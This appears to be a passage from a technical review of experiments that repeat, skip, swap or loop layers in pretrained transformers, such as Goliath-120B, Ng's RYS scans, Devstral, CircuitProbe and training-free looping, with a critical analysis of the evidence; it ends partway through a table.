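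*Prediction ensembling* begins around the midpoint, where the logit lens predictions start to narrow. "Prediction neurons", which are feed-forward neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few particular tokens, also appear there and become most common at about 85% of the model's depth. Lad and colleagues identified them by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's effect on every token in the vocabulary. To test whether these neurons work as a group, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons beat those that used one, and occasionally beat the model's own prediction.

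In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, come to outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues call this stage *residual sharpening* and suggest that it removes unlikely candidates. The feed-forward parts also add longer vectors here than elsewhere. When they ran each of five neighbouring layers in the later half of the stack twice, the final predictions became more concentrated, as one would expect if those layers sharpen them.

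Deletion and swapping support only part of this scheme. They distinguish the layers at either end from the middle layers, which tolerate both changes, but the middle includes both feature engineering and much of prediction ensembling. The evidence for a boundary between those two stages comes from the classifiers, the neuron counts and the logit lens, which is unreliable on some models. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and note that a single layer may take part in more than one stage.

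### Goliath-120B

Hobbyists were running layers out of order before most of these experiments. Goliath-120B, which OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* page dates to 10 November 2023, combines two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 70B called Xwin and Euryale. According to Hugging Face's *Goliath 120B* page, its creator alternated overlapping blocks from the two models. In the block notation, the path is:

The model alternates blocks of layers from Xwin and Euryale in this order: Xwin (0, 16), Euryale (8, 24), Xwin (17, 32), Euryale (25, 40), Xwin (33, 48), Euryale (41, 56), Xwin (49, 64), Euryale (57, 72), Xwin (65, 80).

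The merged model has 137 layers, compared with 80 in each parent, and 118 billion parameters. At each of the eight joins, the stream goes back seven or eight layers. For example, the output of Xwin's layer 15 enters Euryale's layer 8 instead of a layer 16.

People could use Goliath as a conversational model, and OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, listed it. If a layer could use only the output of the layer directly below it, eight such joins should have produced gibberish. Goliath is therefore good evidence that layers can work with a stream that has already passed through deeper ones.

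Goliath is much weaker evidence that the extra layers helped. The benchmark section of its Hugging Face page contains only "Coming soon". Any improvement over the parents could also have come from mixing two differently fine-tuned models. Separating the two effects would require comparing Goliath with both parents and with a 137-layer model built from Xwin alone.

Strictly speaking, Goliath doesn't repeat any layer either. The ranges taken from Xwin never overlap one another, and neither do those taken from Euryale. Some positions in the stack, such as layer 10, appear twice, once in Xwin's version and once in Euryale's. The two versions derive from the same original layer and are probably similar, but Goliath can't show what happens when exactly the same weights run again.

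### Models that read tables

Transformers trained on tables instead of text show how much these results depend on the kind of model. A tabular model receives a table of labelled examples, such as bank customers who did or didn't leave, and predicts the labels for new rows in one pass. In *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in three tabular models (TabPFN v1, TabPFN v2 and TabICL), using 15 datasets.

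Repeating one layer of a tabular model often made no difference, and on some datasets it improved the predictions. Rezaei Balef and colleagues contrast this with the severe damage that Sun and colleagues reported in language models. Some of the contrast may come from the size of the change, because Sun and colleagues' most damaging change replaced a whole stretch of layers with copies of one, while the tabular experiment altered a single layer and left all the others in place.

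Swapping middle layers in TabPFN v2, however, significantly reduced performance, even though classifiers trained on one layer's vectors often worked on later layers' vectors. Rezaei Balef and colleagues infer that these layers may share a representation but perform different operations on it. Their larger study of six models, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), also found that tabular models were considerably more sensitive to swapping than language models.

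The larger study included a small model trained from the start to run a single layer up to six times. It performed almost as well as an ordinary six-layer model, while a model that ran one layer once did clearly worse. Although one layer can learn to replace six in this setting, the layers of a model trained in the usual way have not necessarily all learned the same thing. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Depth Help?* using TabPFN-3, which has 24 layers in its main stack. Replacing the stack with repeated runs of one of its own layers lowered average performance, and so did shuffling or reversing the layers.

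### Sharing a format without sharing a job

Calvo González and colleagues interpret the mild effect of shuffling as a sign that several layers work "at the same level of abstraction". A small example shows why this doesn't mean that the layers do the same job.

Suppose the stream has four entries, layer A adds the first entry to the third, and layer B adds the second entry to the fourth. Starting from (2, 5, 0, 0):

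| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| A, then B | (2, 5, 2, 5) |
| B, then A | (2, 5, 2, 5) |
| A only | (2, 5, 2, 0) |
| A, then A again | (2, 5, 4, 0) |

Suppose layers A and B read from and add to the same stream, but do entirely different things, and neither uses what the other adds. Their order then makes no difference. Replacing B with a second copy of A is still worse than skipping B, because both changes lose B's contribution but the copy also counts A's twice. Sun and colleagues likewise found that replacing layers with copies of the centre layer was worse than skipping them.

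If swapping two layers harms the model, the layers must differ, because swapping identical layers changes nothing. If the swap does no harm, the layers may be identical, or they may do different things that don't depend on each other. Tolerance of reordering is therefore no argument against an ability being located in one particular layer.

Testing whether two layers do the same job requires replacing one with the other. In the same models, Garcia compared copying one layer over another, so that it ran twice, with exchanging the two layers. Garcia measured the effect with KL divergence, which is 0 if the altered model's predictions match the original's and grows as they diverge. In every model tested, exchanging layers changed the predictions no more than copying did, and usually less.

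The size of the gap varied. Qwen3-8B is a clear case of layers that tolerate reordering without doing the same job. Every copy scored at least 0.10, the threshold at which Garcia treats two layers as computing meaningfully different functions, but exchanges had much milder effects. The two tests also identified different layers as redundant. Removing three layers chosen with the exchange test raised perplexity by 10.2%, compared with 48.1% for three chosen with the copying test.

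Neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B are closer to being truly redundant. Copying gave a KL divergence below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs, and only 0.005 for layers 11 and 12. Removing layer 11 raised perplexity by 9.2%, which is an increase of about 0.09 in next-token loss, measured in the same units as KL divergence. The comparison is rough because the texts differed, but it suggests that layer 12 can do much of what layer 11 does. In two Pythia models, Garcia found that the gap between copying and exchanging widened during training.

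Lad and colleagues swapped adjacent layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, then compared what each moved layer added with what it normally adds and with what the layer it had replaced normally adds. In the later layers, where prediction ensembling takes place, a moved feed-forward part still added much the same vector as before, nearly at right angles to its neighbour's, so it kept its distinct function in the wrong position. In the feature-engineering layers before these, a moved feed-forward part added something closer to the usual output of the layer it had replaced than to its own, which suggests that neighbouring layers there have overlapping functions.

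## What happens when a block of middle layers is run twice?

Goliath's success prompted David Noel Ng, a hobbyist who had once worked in neurobiology, to try running a single model's layers twice. He had also noticed in 2023 that a language model could answer a question written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits (*LLM Neuroanatomy*, March 2026). He guessed that early layers translate any input into an internal form, middle layers do the reasoning, and late layers translate the result back. If so, running the middle layers twice might give a model more time to reason.

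### Scanning every block

Ng repeated one block at a time and tried every possible block. An 80-layer model such as Qwen2-72B has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 blocks, which makes 3,241 variants, counting the standard pass. Each variant took a few minutes on two gaming graphics cards. Running a full set of benchmarks on each would have taken years, so he needed short probe tasks.

He first had models write poems and stories for another model to grade, but that was also too slow. He settled on two probes of 16 questions each, with answers only a few numbers long.

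In the arithmetic probe, the model does difficult calculations without any working, such as finding the cube root of 74,088,893,247 to the nearest whole number. In the emotion probe, taken from the benchmark EQ-Bench, the model reads about a social situation and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a character would feel each of several emotions. Ng wanted two tasks with as little in common as possible, so that a block that improved both when repeated would have to be doing something general. But both tasks require bare numbers as answers, so repeating a block could also improve both merely by making the model write numbers more reliably.

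This is a real concern, because Ng found that models often dropped the last digit of an almost correct answer, swapped two digits or added a stray character. Marking such answers simply as wrong would have thrown away information, so he gave partial credit:

score = (1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)) × (1 − p / m)

Here a is the right answer and b is the model's. The scoring program adds zeros to the end of the shorter number until both have m digits, and p is the number of zeros added. Suppose the right answer is 4302459 and the model writes 430245. Adding one zero gives 4302450, which is off by 9, so the first factor is almost exactly 1. The second factor is 1 − 1/7, so the score is 0.857.

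The scoring rule gives high scores to rough estimates. One of Ng's sample questions is 78313086360375 × 88537453126609, whose product has 28 digits. An answer with the right length and first two digits scores more than 0.99, even if the other 26 are wrong. The probe therefore mostly tests whether a model can estimate a result and write a number of the right length, and a higher score doesn't imply that the model calculates more exactly.

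Ng plotted the results as maps, with the start of the repeated block on one axis and its end on the other. Repeating almost any of the last 20 layers of Qwen2-72B lowered the arithmetic score, and so did repeating only the very first ones. Most other blocks that ended before about layer 60 seemed to raise it. The map for emotion ratings looked very different. The best block on the two probes combined was (45, 52), which repeats seven of the model's 80 layers.

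### The leaderboard

Ng applied the same path to calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, and called the result RYS-XLarge, for "repeat your self". He submitted it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models, where it took first place.

Ng reports the changes as percentages of the earlier scores. Converted into points, they look smaller:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
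|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH Lvl 5 (competition mathematics) | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-PRO (harder exam questions) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
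| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

The 17.72% gain on MuSR is relative to a low starting score and amounts to 3.57 points. MuSR and MATH account for nearly all of the improvement in the average, since the gain on BBH and the loss on IFEval roughly cancel out, and the other two changes are under half a point. Ng gives no margins of error, and changes that small could easily be noise.

The model's score fell on IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit. *Adding Evaluation Results*, the update that entered the scores on the model's Hugging Face page, lists the same score of 79.96. The repeated block may have made the model slightly worse at following such instructions while making it better at mathematics.

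### How much of the winner's lead could be luck?

Ng picked the best of 3,240 blocks based on 32 questions. Some of that block's lead on those questions must have been luck, and a simplified version of the scan shows how much of it could have been.

Suppose that each of 16 answers is either right or wrong, that repeating a block has no effect, and that every variant has an even chance on each question. The standard error of a variant's score is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125. A normally distributed score lands at least 3.4 standard errors above its average about once in 3,000 tries, so the best of 3,240 independent variants would score about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.44, above its true level. That variant would probably get 14 or 15 questions right, although it was no better than a standard pass, which gets 8 right on average.

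The real scan was less vulnerable than this because partial credit varies less from item to item than a mark of 0 or 1. If item scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.05 and the luckiest variant would gain about 0.18.

All variants answered the same questions, so a question's difficulty doesn't affect the comparison between them; only changes in the answers do. If repeating a useless block typically moved each question's score up or down by 0.1, the standard error of the average change over 16 questions would be 0.1/√16 = 0.025. The best of 3,240 such blocks would then show a gain of about 0.09 by chance. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a gain of several hundredths on the small arithmetic probe needs checking.

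The overlap between neighbouring blocks reduces the problem further, because (45, 52) and (45, 53) run nearly the same layers and so their chance errors are correlated. If the 3,240 variants behaved like 100 independent ones, chance alone would put the best score about 2.5 standard errors above the mean instead of 3.5. However, the same correlation can make a map of the scores look more convincing than it is. A whole patch of neighbouring blocks may score well because they all happen to suit the same few questions, so the cells in that patch aren't independent confirmations of the result.

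The leaderboard results address the selection problem much better. Ng chose the block using only arithmetic and emotion ratings, and says he never looked at five of the leaderboard's six benchmarks (IFEval, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-PRO) during development. A block that did well on 32 probe questions only by luck wouldn't be expected to do well on hundreds of unrelated ones. The gain on MuSR also can't come from getting better at writing long numbers, because MuSR is a multiple-choice test.

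But the leaderboard tested only the winning block. Its results are evidence that repeating (45, 52) helped this model on some tasks, but they don't show whether repeating (44, 52) or (47, 50) would have done just as well, or whether another use of the extra computation would have helped more. Ng's most striking claim is about the block's exact boundaries, and the only evidence for it comes from the scans.

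### Are there indivisible circuits?

Ng put the claim most strongly under the username dnhkng, in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), an announcement on the forum Hacker News. According to dnhkng, repeating a single layer does nothing, repeating too few layers does nothing either, and repeating too many makes the model worse. Only blocks of about seven layers work. He inferred that training produces "discrete functional circuits" that work only when kept whole. (The announcement also says that all the leaderboard benchmarks improved, which overlooks IFEval.)

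Ng's clearest example comes from the more recent GLM-4.7. On its arithmetic map, scores rose when the repeated block (i, j), which stops just before layer j, had j between 43 and 46. The gain collapsed once the block included layer 46. The emotion map had no such region. Ng proposed that a different circuit begins at layer 46, and that repeating even its first layer disrupts the arithmetic circuit before it. On this view, the region marks an arithmetic "organ" with a boundary on each side.

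The patch is missing from the emotion map, which is evidence that the block is selective for arithmetic, at least compared with emotion ratings. The boundaries are also supposed to show that the block's layers form a unit, but a sharp boundary can appear even when the layers don't form a unit.

Suppose repeating each of layers 43, 44 and 45 adds two points to the arithmetic score, and repeating layer 46 costs seven. The effects simply add up:

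| Repeated block | Effects add up | Indivisible circuit in layers 43 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| (43, 44) | +2 | 0 |
| (43, 45) | +4 | 0 |
| (43, 46) | +6 | +6 |
| (43, 47) | −1 | −1 |

The numbers are invented, but both accounts produce the same abrupt fall when layer 46 is added to the block. They differ on shorter blocks. Repeating only part of the block should give no gain if the circuit is indivisible, but some of the gain if the effects add up. Ng reports that repeating too few layers gives no improvement, which favours an indivisible circuit, but a gain of two points would be hard to detect with 16 questions.

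Even his original model fits the claim poorly. The arithmetic map for Qwen2-72B shows improvement across a wide range of start and end points, not only for blocks of about seven layers. The winning block has seven layers, but it is just the highest point in that range.

Ng's later study of Qwen3.5-27B is a better test, because he searched more widely and then re-measured the leading paths with more questions. In the initial scan of single blocks, (24, 35), which has eleven layers, ranked first. He also tried repeating individual layers, and used a beam search to build more complicated paths. The search started from good blocks, added another repeated block to each (sometimes the same one again), tested the results, and kept only the best few to extend further. It evaluated 3,024 candidates.

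He then trained a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts a path's score without running it, on about 4,600 measurements. It rated two million paths, far more than he could have tested directly. Finally, he re-measured leading candidates on 120 arithmetic items and 139 emotion items, which reduces the standard error to a little over a third of what it is with 16 items.

The elaborate search was of little use, because the paths with the best balance of score and added computation each repeated just one block of neighbouring layers, such as (31, 34). Repeating more blocks brought no further benefit.

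One of the best paths repeated only layer 33. This raised the emotion score by 0.0945, while the best gain from an eight-layer block was 0.1009. Repeating one layer therefore gave 94% of the larger block's gain with an eighth of the added computation. The difference of 0.0064 may be noise. If the two paths' scores typically differed by 0.1 on an item, the standard error of the difference over 139 items would be about 0.0085.

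This contradicts the claim that repeating a single layer does nothing. Treating layer 33 as a complete circuit would avoid the contradiction, but it would also remove most of the claim's content, because a circuit would no longer need several layers. The result also makes it less clear what a winning block in a scan shows. Block (24, 35) contains layer 33, so the effect of repeating all eleven layers in the first scan may have come mostly from that one.

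The result for layer 33 comes from Qwen3.5-27B rather than Qwen2-72B or GLM-4.7, and it concerns emotion ratings, so arithmetic might still depend on a longer unit in some models. To show this, a researcher would have to test the block, its parts and its neighbours on enough questions to tell a small gain from none.

### Devstral and Phi-4

Other people soon repeated Ng's experiments. In *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* (2026), a Hacker News user called xlayn reported the most dramatic improvement so far. The model was Devstral-24B, which is built for programming, and the path ran layers 12 to 14 twice. On the first 50 questions of each test:

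| Test | Standard pass | Layers 12 to 14 repeated | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction (BBH) | 0.22 | 0.76 | 27 |
| Math problems (GSM8K, strict scoring) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Code generation (MBPP) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 3 |

Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gain in the first row. Even if the two runs had used different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.08, and the gain is more than six times that. The gains on GSM8K and MBPP are 1.6 and 0.7 standard errors by the same calculation, so they are much weaker evidence.

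The starting score on logical deduction is strangely low. Each question gives a few clues about the order of five objects and offers five options, so guessing would score 0.20. A 24-billion-parameter model that scores 0.48 on multi-step math problems should do better than guessing.

On the standard pass, Devstral may have been failing at something other than deduction. In this version of the test, the model writes out its reasoning and answer, and a program searches the text for the answer. If the model solved 75% of the problems but stated its answer in a recognisable form only 30% of the time, it would score about 0.22. Repeating a block could then raise the score to 0.75 by fixing the form of the answers, without improving deduction. Westerhoff and colleagues found that one gain in their own experiments came entirely from such a fix. Reading the standard pass's wrong answers, or scoring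 them with a more forgiving program, would show whether the same is true of Devstral's gain.

xlayn later ran the full tests instead of the first 50 questions, and wrote that the modified model did much better on GSM8K but "lost a bit on the other categories". The original command covered GSM8K, logical deduction, MBPP and IFEval. If the full run used the same tests, logical deduction was among those that fell, so its earlier gain of 27 answers in 50 disappeared. Adding more questions would be unlikely to erase a gain that large, but a change in how the model wrote its answers, or how the program read them, could.

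The tests were also less independent of the selection than Ng's leaderboard was. Choosing blocks by arithmetic and emotion ratings had not produced a better Devstral, so xlayn added a "reasoning" probe made from a small subset of the final test's benchmark problems. The chosen block had therefore already done well on the kind of question used to evaluate it. However, xlayn compared only about ten blocks, so a high score was less likely to be due to luck than in a scan of thousands.

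xlayn agreed with Ng about the boundaries, and wrote that moving a block by one layer makes the effect disappear or reverse. The published scan of Phi-4, a 40-layer model, allows a direct check. The reasoning scores are all multiples of 1/17, so that probe evidently has 17 questions. The standard pass scored 0.741 on arithmetic and answered 16 of the 17 reasoning questions correctly.

| Repeated block | Change in arithmetic score | Reasoning questions correct |
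|---|---|---|
| (6, 9) | +0.040 | 16 |
| (6, 10) | +0.072 | 15 |
| (6, 11) | +0.076 | 17 |
| (6, 12) | +0.029 | 16 |

Block (6, 11) did best overall, but on reasoning it beat the standard pass by only one question. On arithmetic, repeating three of its five layers gave about half of the full block's gain, and repeating four gave nearly all of it, whereas an indivisible five-layer circuit would have given no gain until all five were repeated.

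The same data can be used to test whether the effects of repeating single layers add up. From the table, repeating layer 9 appears to raise the score by 0.032, repeating layer 10 to raise it by 0.004, and repeating layer 11 to lower it by 0.047. Repeating all three should therefore lower the score by about 0.011, and repeating block (9, 12) did lower it by 0.016. Adding the effects works less well for later layers, where it predicts a gain of 0.016 for block (12, 15) but the score fell by 0.015. Either the layers interact or the probe is too noisy to support sums of such small differences.

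The Hacker News discussion of the Devstral result produced two other explanations worth testing. One commenter suggested that a repeated block might contain all of one useful circuit and only part of another. Repeating the block would then help overall if repeating the complete circuit helped more than repeating part of the other one hurt. This explanation still assumes that circuits exist, but not that the best block to repeat starts and ends where a circuit does.

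Another commenter suggested that repetition might help by disrupting something that had been holding the model back, perhaps a side effect of later training, without adding any reasoning. Testing this would take only one more run of the same questions, with the block skipped. The score could rise if the commenter is right, but it should fall if the block refines an answer.

### Short probes and longer tests

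*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) aims to predict which blocks are worth repeating without scanning them all. The method measures how much each layer changes the residual stream and looks for places where the size of the change stabilizes, usually 10% to 25% of the way up the model. It also flags a second kind of block near the top, where the changes are unusually large. The predictions take minutes on a CPU, compared with hours on a GPU for a scan.

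The Mistral-7B result is the most useful for judging Ng's claims because it shows that a short probe can suggest a large gain in reasoning when a broader test shows a loss. Repeating block (2, 5) raised the model's score on a short reasoning probe from 5 correct answers out of 17 (29.4%) to 12 (70.6%). On a broader test of 250 reasoning questions, the same repetition lowered its score from 52.8% to 47.2%.

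The broader test combined 100 GSM8K problems with 150 questions from three parts of BBH. Panuganti ran it on six models:

| Model | Standard pass | With repetition | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
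| Mistral-7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. Most of the changes are too small to establish this. If the two runs were independent and scored near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, or 11 answers. The comparison is more precise than that because both runs used the same questions, but a change of one, four or six answers is still weak evidence. TinyLlama's gain is the clearest. Ng's results at 27 and 72 billion parameters are also evidence against a simple rule based on size, though he used different blocks and different tests.

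Another reason for doubt is that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's starting score was almost ten points higher than that of its 7-billion-parameter relative. The scoring program marked an answer as correct if the generated text contained the expected answer, and it also ran a numerical check for GSM8K. This avoids penalising a model for an unusual format, but it may reward one that mentions the right option in passing. Repeating layers could also change how often a model does this.

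Panuganti also states that moving a good block by even one layer removes its benefit. The scans of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B can't show this, because they covered only ten and twelve blocks, with starting points five layers apart. They did show that block length can matter. Extending Mistral's block from (2, 5) to (2, 7) turned a gain of seven answers on the short probe into a loss of one. The change is abrupt, but the longer test had already shown that this probe is unreliable.

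### Repeating the first layers

The blocks that did best in these scans start at very different depths. Ng's block in Qwen2-72B starts 56% of the way up the stack, and the best block in Phi-4 starts at 15%. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found that the best place was in the first tenth of the stack, where Ng's map of Qwen2-72B showed that repetition could do damage.

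In one study, researchers tested four small Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They replaced one attention layer at a time with several consecutive copies of itself, rather than repeating a block. Without further training, they tested the models on ten tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language and reasoning tests.

Repeating a layer one extra time raised scores by an average of 8.8% when the layer was in the first tenth of the stack. Repeating middle layers had mixed effects, and repeating late layers mostly lowered scores. The gains from repeating early layers levelled off after one or two extra copies. In brief trials on two larger models, repeating the first layer raised scores by an average of 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

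All these gains are relative to the original score. In the 160-million-parameter model, repeating the first layer raised the score on a task about parts of words from 0.38 to 0.44. That is a relative gain of 16%, but only three more correct answers, because the task has 50 questions. The gains also varied widely between tasks, and Eyal and colleagues found that they depended more on the task than on the size of the model.

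The test program scores these models by comparing the probabilities they give to the available answers, so they don't have to write anything. Repetition therefore can't have raised the scores by repairing the format of a written answer, which is the main doubt about the Devstral result. It could still have changed a general preference for some options over others, and the results don't show that the models would write better solutions.

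Eyal and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the attention weights, which determine how much information each word takes from the others. In one task, the model has to pick the word that doesn't belong in a list. When they repeated the first layer of the 160-million-parameter model, attention from the other words to the odd one out generally decreased, as one would expect if the repeat helped to separate it from the group. However, they examined only questions that the altered model got right and the original got wrong. To link the change in attention to the improvement, they would also need to check whether the change was absent where repetition didn't help.

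They also tried repetition with some training, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. After the repeated layer they added a small network, called a Weighter, that learned how much of the original layer's output and the copy's to pass on. It gave almost all the weight to the copy when the repeated layer was near the bottom, and much less when it was higher up. After fine-tuning, models with a Weighter never did worse than the original model. The Weighter could give a harmful copy little weight, but it also added trainable parameters, so the advantage can't all be credited to repetition. Versions that mixed the two outputs in fixed proportions, without a Weighter, also improved when the repeated layer was one of the first.

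The first-layer results may disagree with Ng's for several reasons. Ng's models are far larger, his arithmetic probe requires a written number, and he repeated whole layers, including the feed-forward parts. The trial on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the early-layer gains are not confined to Pythia. Running Ng's block scan on a Pythia model, or the BIG-bench tasks on Qwen2-72B with its first layer repeated, would show whether the disagreement comes from the model or the test.

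## Do the gains from repetition survive fair comparison and training?

Repeating a block adds computation per token, so even when it raises a score, the same amount of extra computation might have raised the score more if used another way. When repeating a block doesn't help, a second run might still be useful if the block's input were more like what it usually receives, or if the model had been trained with the repetition. Several groups tested these possibilities in 2026.

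### Averaging the second run with the first

Write B(h) for the stream after one run of a block that received h, and F(h) = B(h) − h for what the block adds. A plain repeat produces

B(B(h)) = h + F(h) + F(h + F(h)).

In training, only the layers above the block receive h + F(h). A plain repeat feeds that vector back into the block, so the layers above receive a stream to which the block has added twice instead of once. Neither input necessarily resembles anything from training.

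In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, ran every possible block three times, and tested each version on WinoGrande. Every version scored below the standard pass's 68.75%, and some fell nearly to the 50% expected from guessing. Ng's scans had found many helpful blocks, but Ng ran each block only twice and used much larger models and different tests.

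Lys and colleagues then softened the repeat by averaging. Let s₀ be the stream at the end of the block in the standard pass, and let ŝ₀ = s₀. For each extra run t:

s_t = B(ŝ_{t−1})

ŝ_t = (s₀ + s₁ + … + s_t) / (t + 1)

The average ŝ_t goes into the next run, or on to the rest of the model after the last one. With one extra run, the stream ends up halfway between the standard result and the plain repeat. Another version mixes only the newest result with the standard one:

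ŝ_t = η s₀ + (1 − η) s_t

where η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the standard result to keep. A third version weights the results by their similarity to s₀.

They chose one block per model by its WinoGrande score (layers 10 to 13 in Gemma 2 2B) and kept it for five other tests. The simple average did best overall. These are its changes in percentage points:

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
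|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (used to choose the block) | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC Easy | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| ARC Challenge | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.06 | not reported |
| HellaSwag | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

Every change is smaller than the score's margin of error. The Gemma results are more persuasive together than separately, since eight of the ten scores on the other five tests went up and only one went down. The Llama results show no such pattern. Lys and colleagues suspect that Gemma tolerates repetition better because it normalises each layer's output as well as its input, which would limit how much repeating a layer can change the residual stream.

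They also replaced the loop's contribution with random noise of the same size. In Gemma 2 2B, the noise lowered five of the six scores and left MMLU almost unchanged. This is evidence against one explanation from the Hacker News discussion of Devstral, that repetition helps by disrupting something harmful. That explanation could still hold if the disruption has to point in a particular direction.

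### Layers as steps of a differential equation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, arrived at a similar remedy from numerical analysis. A differential equation such as dx/dt = F(x) gives the speed at which x changes, and Euler's method solves it approximately by taking short straight steps:

x(t + step) ≈ x(t) + step × F(x(t)).

With a step of 1, the right-hand side is x + F(x), exactly what a layer or a block computes. On this reading, one run of the block carries the stream from time 0 to time 1, and K plain runs carry it to time K, whereas the layers above learned to work with the stream at time 1. Chen and colleagues therefore cover the same stretch of time in K smaller steps:

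x_{k+1} = x_k + (1/K) F(x_k) = (1 − 1/K) x_k + (1/K) B(x_k).

Suppose the stream is the single number 1 and the block adds half of its input. One standard pass gives 1.5, and a plain repeat gives 2.25. Two half-steps give 1.25 and then 1.5625, which is much closer to the standard 1.5.

The example also shows a weakness in the theory. With more and smaller steps, the result approaches the equation's exact solution, about 1.65. But the layers above received 1.5 in training, so a more accurate solution isn't necessarily a better input for them. A toy network that Chen and colleagues trained behaves this way, doing best with no repetition. Its error was 0.015 on the standard pass, 0.36 with two half-steps and 1.04 with eight steps of one eighth. Plain repetition was far worse, with an error of 2.88 for two runs and 335 for eight.

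Their final method stays closer to the standard pass by mixing its output back in:

output = β B(x₀) + (1 − β) x_K

where x_K is the result of the K small steps. Setting β to 1 restores the standard pass.

A block of layers can be repeated as a whole or layer by layer. For block (2, 4), the first method gives 2-3-2-3 and the second gives 2-2-3-3. The two work about equally well in ordinary models. They differ in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If the whole block repeats, the router in layer 2 receives a changed stream the second time and may pick different experts. Repeating layer by layer lets the model keep the experts picked the first time. In Moonlight-16B-A3B, repeating the whole block lowered the score on the science test GPQA by 2.0 points, while repeating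 layer by layer raised it by 0.9. Layer-by-layer repetition is not always better in these models. In Qwen1.5-MoE, it lowered the score on the science test OpenBookQA by 1.4 points, while repeating the whole block raised it by 1.0.

Chen and colleagues tested seven model families on 45 combinations of model and benchmark. Scores rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of them, stayed within 0.3 points in 12 and fell in the other six, mostly with small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. The largest gains were on difficult multiple-choice exams. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 33.7% to 35.7% on GPQA, where the gain amounts to nine more correct answers out of 448. These figures come from the best configuration for each model family, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

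In a cleaner test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chen and colleagues fixed the block (layers 22 to 24) before scoring anything. All eight accuracy scores rose, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The gains are small, but selection does not easily explain their consistency.

The size of the block mattered a great deal. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, Chen and colleagues took two half-steps through blocks of different lengths around the middle and averaged the scores on 16 tasks:

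| Layers in the block | Change in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

Ng claimed that only repeating blocks of about seven layers helps. Here, repeating four layers worked best, repeating six did harm, and repeating a single layer may have helped slightly. The best block size evidently depends on the model and the method of repetition, so it is a poor guide to the size of any circuit in the model.

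### What else could the computation buy?

Softening a repeat doesn't reduce the computation, because the block still runs in full. If a model has N layers and repeats m of them once, each token takes about (N + m)/N times as much computation. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so repeating nine of them multiplies the computation per token by 45/36 = 1.25. A 1,000-token answer then takes as much computation as a 1,250-token answer from the unaltered model.

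Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, argue that a loop should beat two rivals before anyone calls it useful. The first is its twin, the same model after identical training on the same data, in the same order, without the loop. The second is the best unlooped use of the same computation, such as letting the twin write longer answers. In symbols, with L for the looped model and U for its twin, the loop must pass both tests:

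accuracy(L) − accuracy(U) > 0

accuracy(L) − (best unlooped accuracy at no greater cost than L) > 0

The first test removes any benefit of extra training, and the second any benefit that extra computation would have brought anyway.

They added loops to Qwen3.5 base models while fine-tuning them on written-out reasoning. The short fine-tunes used 100 million tokens and the long ones at least 400 million. The figures for the short fine-tunes are average accuracies over GSM8K and the mathematics test MATH-500. The figures for the long ones are averages over those two tests and three harder ones.

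| Model and fine-tune | Layer runs per token | Twin | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, short | 24 → 30 | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4B, short | 32 → 40 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
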